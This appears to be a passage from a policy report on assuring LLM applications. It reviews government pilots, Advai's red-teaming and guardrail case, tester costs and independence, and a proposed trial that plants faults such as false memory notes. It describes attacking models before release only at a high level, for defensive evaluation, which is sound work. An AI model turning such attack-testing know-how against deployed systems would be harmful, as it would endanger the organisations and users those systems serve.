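Staff from 21 Australian government agencies volunteered to test a process check, a draft tool for assessing the impact of AI, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports that the volunteers found gaps in the tool's sections on risk assessment and legal review. They were probably more interested in the tool than staff at the average agency, so a compulsory version might meet more resistance.

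DSIT's portfolio of assurance techniques includes two relevant cases, both written by the organisations that developed the methods. In the first, *Robustness Assurance Framework for Guardrail Implementation in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (December 2023), the testing company Advai describes attacking a client's model before release, setting guardrails around the weaknesses it finds, and updating them as new attacks appear. Advai says this can "immunise" models against similar attacks, but that word is too strong given the later experiments with adaptive attackers.

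Advai names no client and gives no measurements, so readers cannot tell what it found or what a client decided. It acknowledges that the work requires continual investment and specialised knowledge from the client, and is not guaranteed to succeed. Advai adds that its measures "simply skew the risk calculation in favour of deploying" the model. A retailer should also want a bad test result to be able to stop a release, because otherwise the test is not useful.

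The second account is The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*. The institute is a research body that does not sell the systems concerned, but it is describing its own method. Suppliers and government customers fill in a shared "system card" with evidence on law, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. Officials assess the card before buying and deploying a system, then keep checking the remaining risks while the system is in use. The account describes how this should work and reports no trial of the method on a named system.

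### Who pays for the testing

Several participants published the time they spent, including the software company Unique, which gave its figures in Unique's *AI Verify Foundation*.

| Application | Owner's effort | Tester's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unique's investment research assistant | About 16 hours | About 60 hours |
| JobStreet's job recommendations | 4 workdays | 40 workdays |
| AGILTrust | 18 days | 29 days |
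| Medical school's voicebot | About 1 week | 30 days |
| Bank employees' assistant | 2 people, about 4 weeks | Fewer than 3 people, about 2 weeks |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because participants counted time differently and tested different things, but they show that an outside test takes weeks of work for some applications. At an assumed $1,000 a day, JobStreet's 40 tester days would cost $40,000, more than five times the yearly fraud loss that the retailer accepts for its refund assistant. The retailer could not justify that expense on fraud alone, but the possible $500,000 cost of a data leak might justify it.

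Repeat tests should be cheaper. Of its 40 days on JobStreet, AIDX spent 30 understanding the application, choosing industries and preparing data, and only ten analysing results and drafting the report. If the retailer could reuse all the preparation, a retest might cost nearer $10,000. That is optimistic because new attacks and features need new preparation.

Guidance and introductions through the sandbox are free, but the testing firm may charge a fee. The foundation has been working towards paying part of that fee for application owners, on conditions that include testing in Singapore. After the pilot, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" of testing, especially for organisations without LLM experts or large security budgets. Subsidies can help these organisations with a first test, but those that rely on one still need a budget for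 retests after it ends, or their evidence will go out of date.

### Access, skills and independence

Testers need access to more than the chat window. Confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions caused difficulties in five of the 17 pilot cases, and in four the testers could not see enough of the steps inside the application. Advai had better access when it tested CheckMate, an application for checking suspected scams, and could design better attacks because it knew how each step passed work to the next.

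Customers are often in a weaker position than testers because they may depend on a supplier with little reason to disclose faults. The Alan Turing Institute proposes contract clauses that oblige suppliers to share information, but still lists reluctant suppliers as a limitation. The retailer should ask for version histories, test results and notice of changes before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another supplier. If the supplier refuses, the retailer can record the missing evidence as a doubt in its assurance case and limit what the assistant may do.

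Some skill shortages were unexpected. Thirteen of the 17 pilot cases had trouble finding or generating relevant test data, and much of the solution came from people who knew the subject. Vulcan needed native Thai speakers to write realistic messages in Roman letters, and the hospital needed a doctor to define a correct summary. A retailer that hires a technical firm should therefore also set aside time for its own refund specialists to contribute. Otherwise the firm may test against a definition of fraud that doesn't fit the retailer.

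An outside tester can also have a conflict of interest. Vulcan, which found weaknesses in the bank's assistant, sells guardrails and monitoring that could address them. A firm that tests for free or for a small fee may hope to win a contract later. These interests don't make the findings false, but the retailer could pay one firm to test and let other firms compete to supply the fixes.

The way a test is run can also limit the tester's independence. SEEK ran the JobStreet test cases on its own platform and sent the outputs to AIDX. This protected SEEK's systems, but AIDX had to rely on SEEK to return every result. A tester in this position could number the cases, account for all of them afterwards, and watch a random sample being run.

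In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit AI testers. This could help customers recognise competent firms, but the firms would still have an incentive to please the clients who pay them. It would be useful to require, as a condition of accreditation, that two firms test the same application without seeing each other's results, which would also show how far their verdicts agree.

### Comparing combined assurance with testing alone

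None of these pilots and case studies compares combined assurance with testing alone on incidents, detection time or cost. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, has committed to publishing an evaluation of its AI Live Testing programme after about 12 months. The evaluation may add evidence from live use, but determining whether combined assurance works better than testing alone requires a comparison group.

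Simply counting reported incidents would be misleading. A company that monitors its application will find incidents that another company misses, so the better-protected group could appear less safe. A fair study can avoid this by planting faults whose starting times the researchers know:

1. Recruit 40 applications and give each the same security test before release.
2. Randomly assign 20 to testing alone, with a retest after a year, and 20 to combined assurance, with process checks, monitoring and retests after changes.
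3. Have an outside team plant six harmless faults in each application on random dates, such as an outdated policy document, a former employee's restored access or a false note in memory. The team blocks any real payment or disclosure and removes each fault after 30 days.
4. Record how long staff take to notice and repair each fault, how many false alarms they investigate, and what everything costs.
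5. At the end, have assessors who do not know the groups examine equal random samples of logs from both for real incidents.

Both groups would keep their ordinary complaint handling and emergency procedures. The study's organisers would also need authority to intervene if they saw serious harm.

Each group would face 120 planted faults, but faults in the same application are not independent, because a careless team may miss several. With a correlation of 0.2, the earlier formula for related attempts gives 120 / (1 + 5 × 0.2), or 60 effective faults per group. If testing alone catches 50% of faults within two weeks and combined assurance catches 75%, a study needs about 55 effective faults per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Forty applications should therefore be just enough.

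Showing a reduction in real incidents would be much harder. If 20% of applications had a serious incident each year under testing alone and 10% did under combined assurance, the study would need about 200 applications in each group. The total of about 400 is more than 13 times the number the Singapore pilot and sandbox had tested by May 2026. A first study should therefore focus on detection time and cost, and treat any real incidents it finds as supporting evidence.

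The cost comparison should include employees' time as well as software. For the refund assistant, grading alone would cost $1,500 a year. Adding half an hour of daily review, at the assumed $30 an hour for employee checks, would raise the yearly cost of monitoring to about $7,000, the same as 35 improper refunds of $200. An attack that produced 20 such refunds an hour would cost that much in 1 hour and 45 minutes, so monitoring could pay for itself by stopping one attack two hours sooner. The planted faults would show whether monitoring works that quickly.

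Some organisations may refuse to leave an application without monitoring for a year. They could instead start every application with testing alone and add the other checks to each one in a randomly chosen month, so that every application has combined assurance by the end. Researchers would then have to account for events that affect all the applications at once, such as a new model or a wave of attacks.
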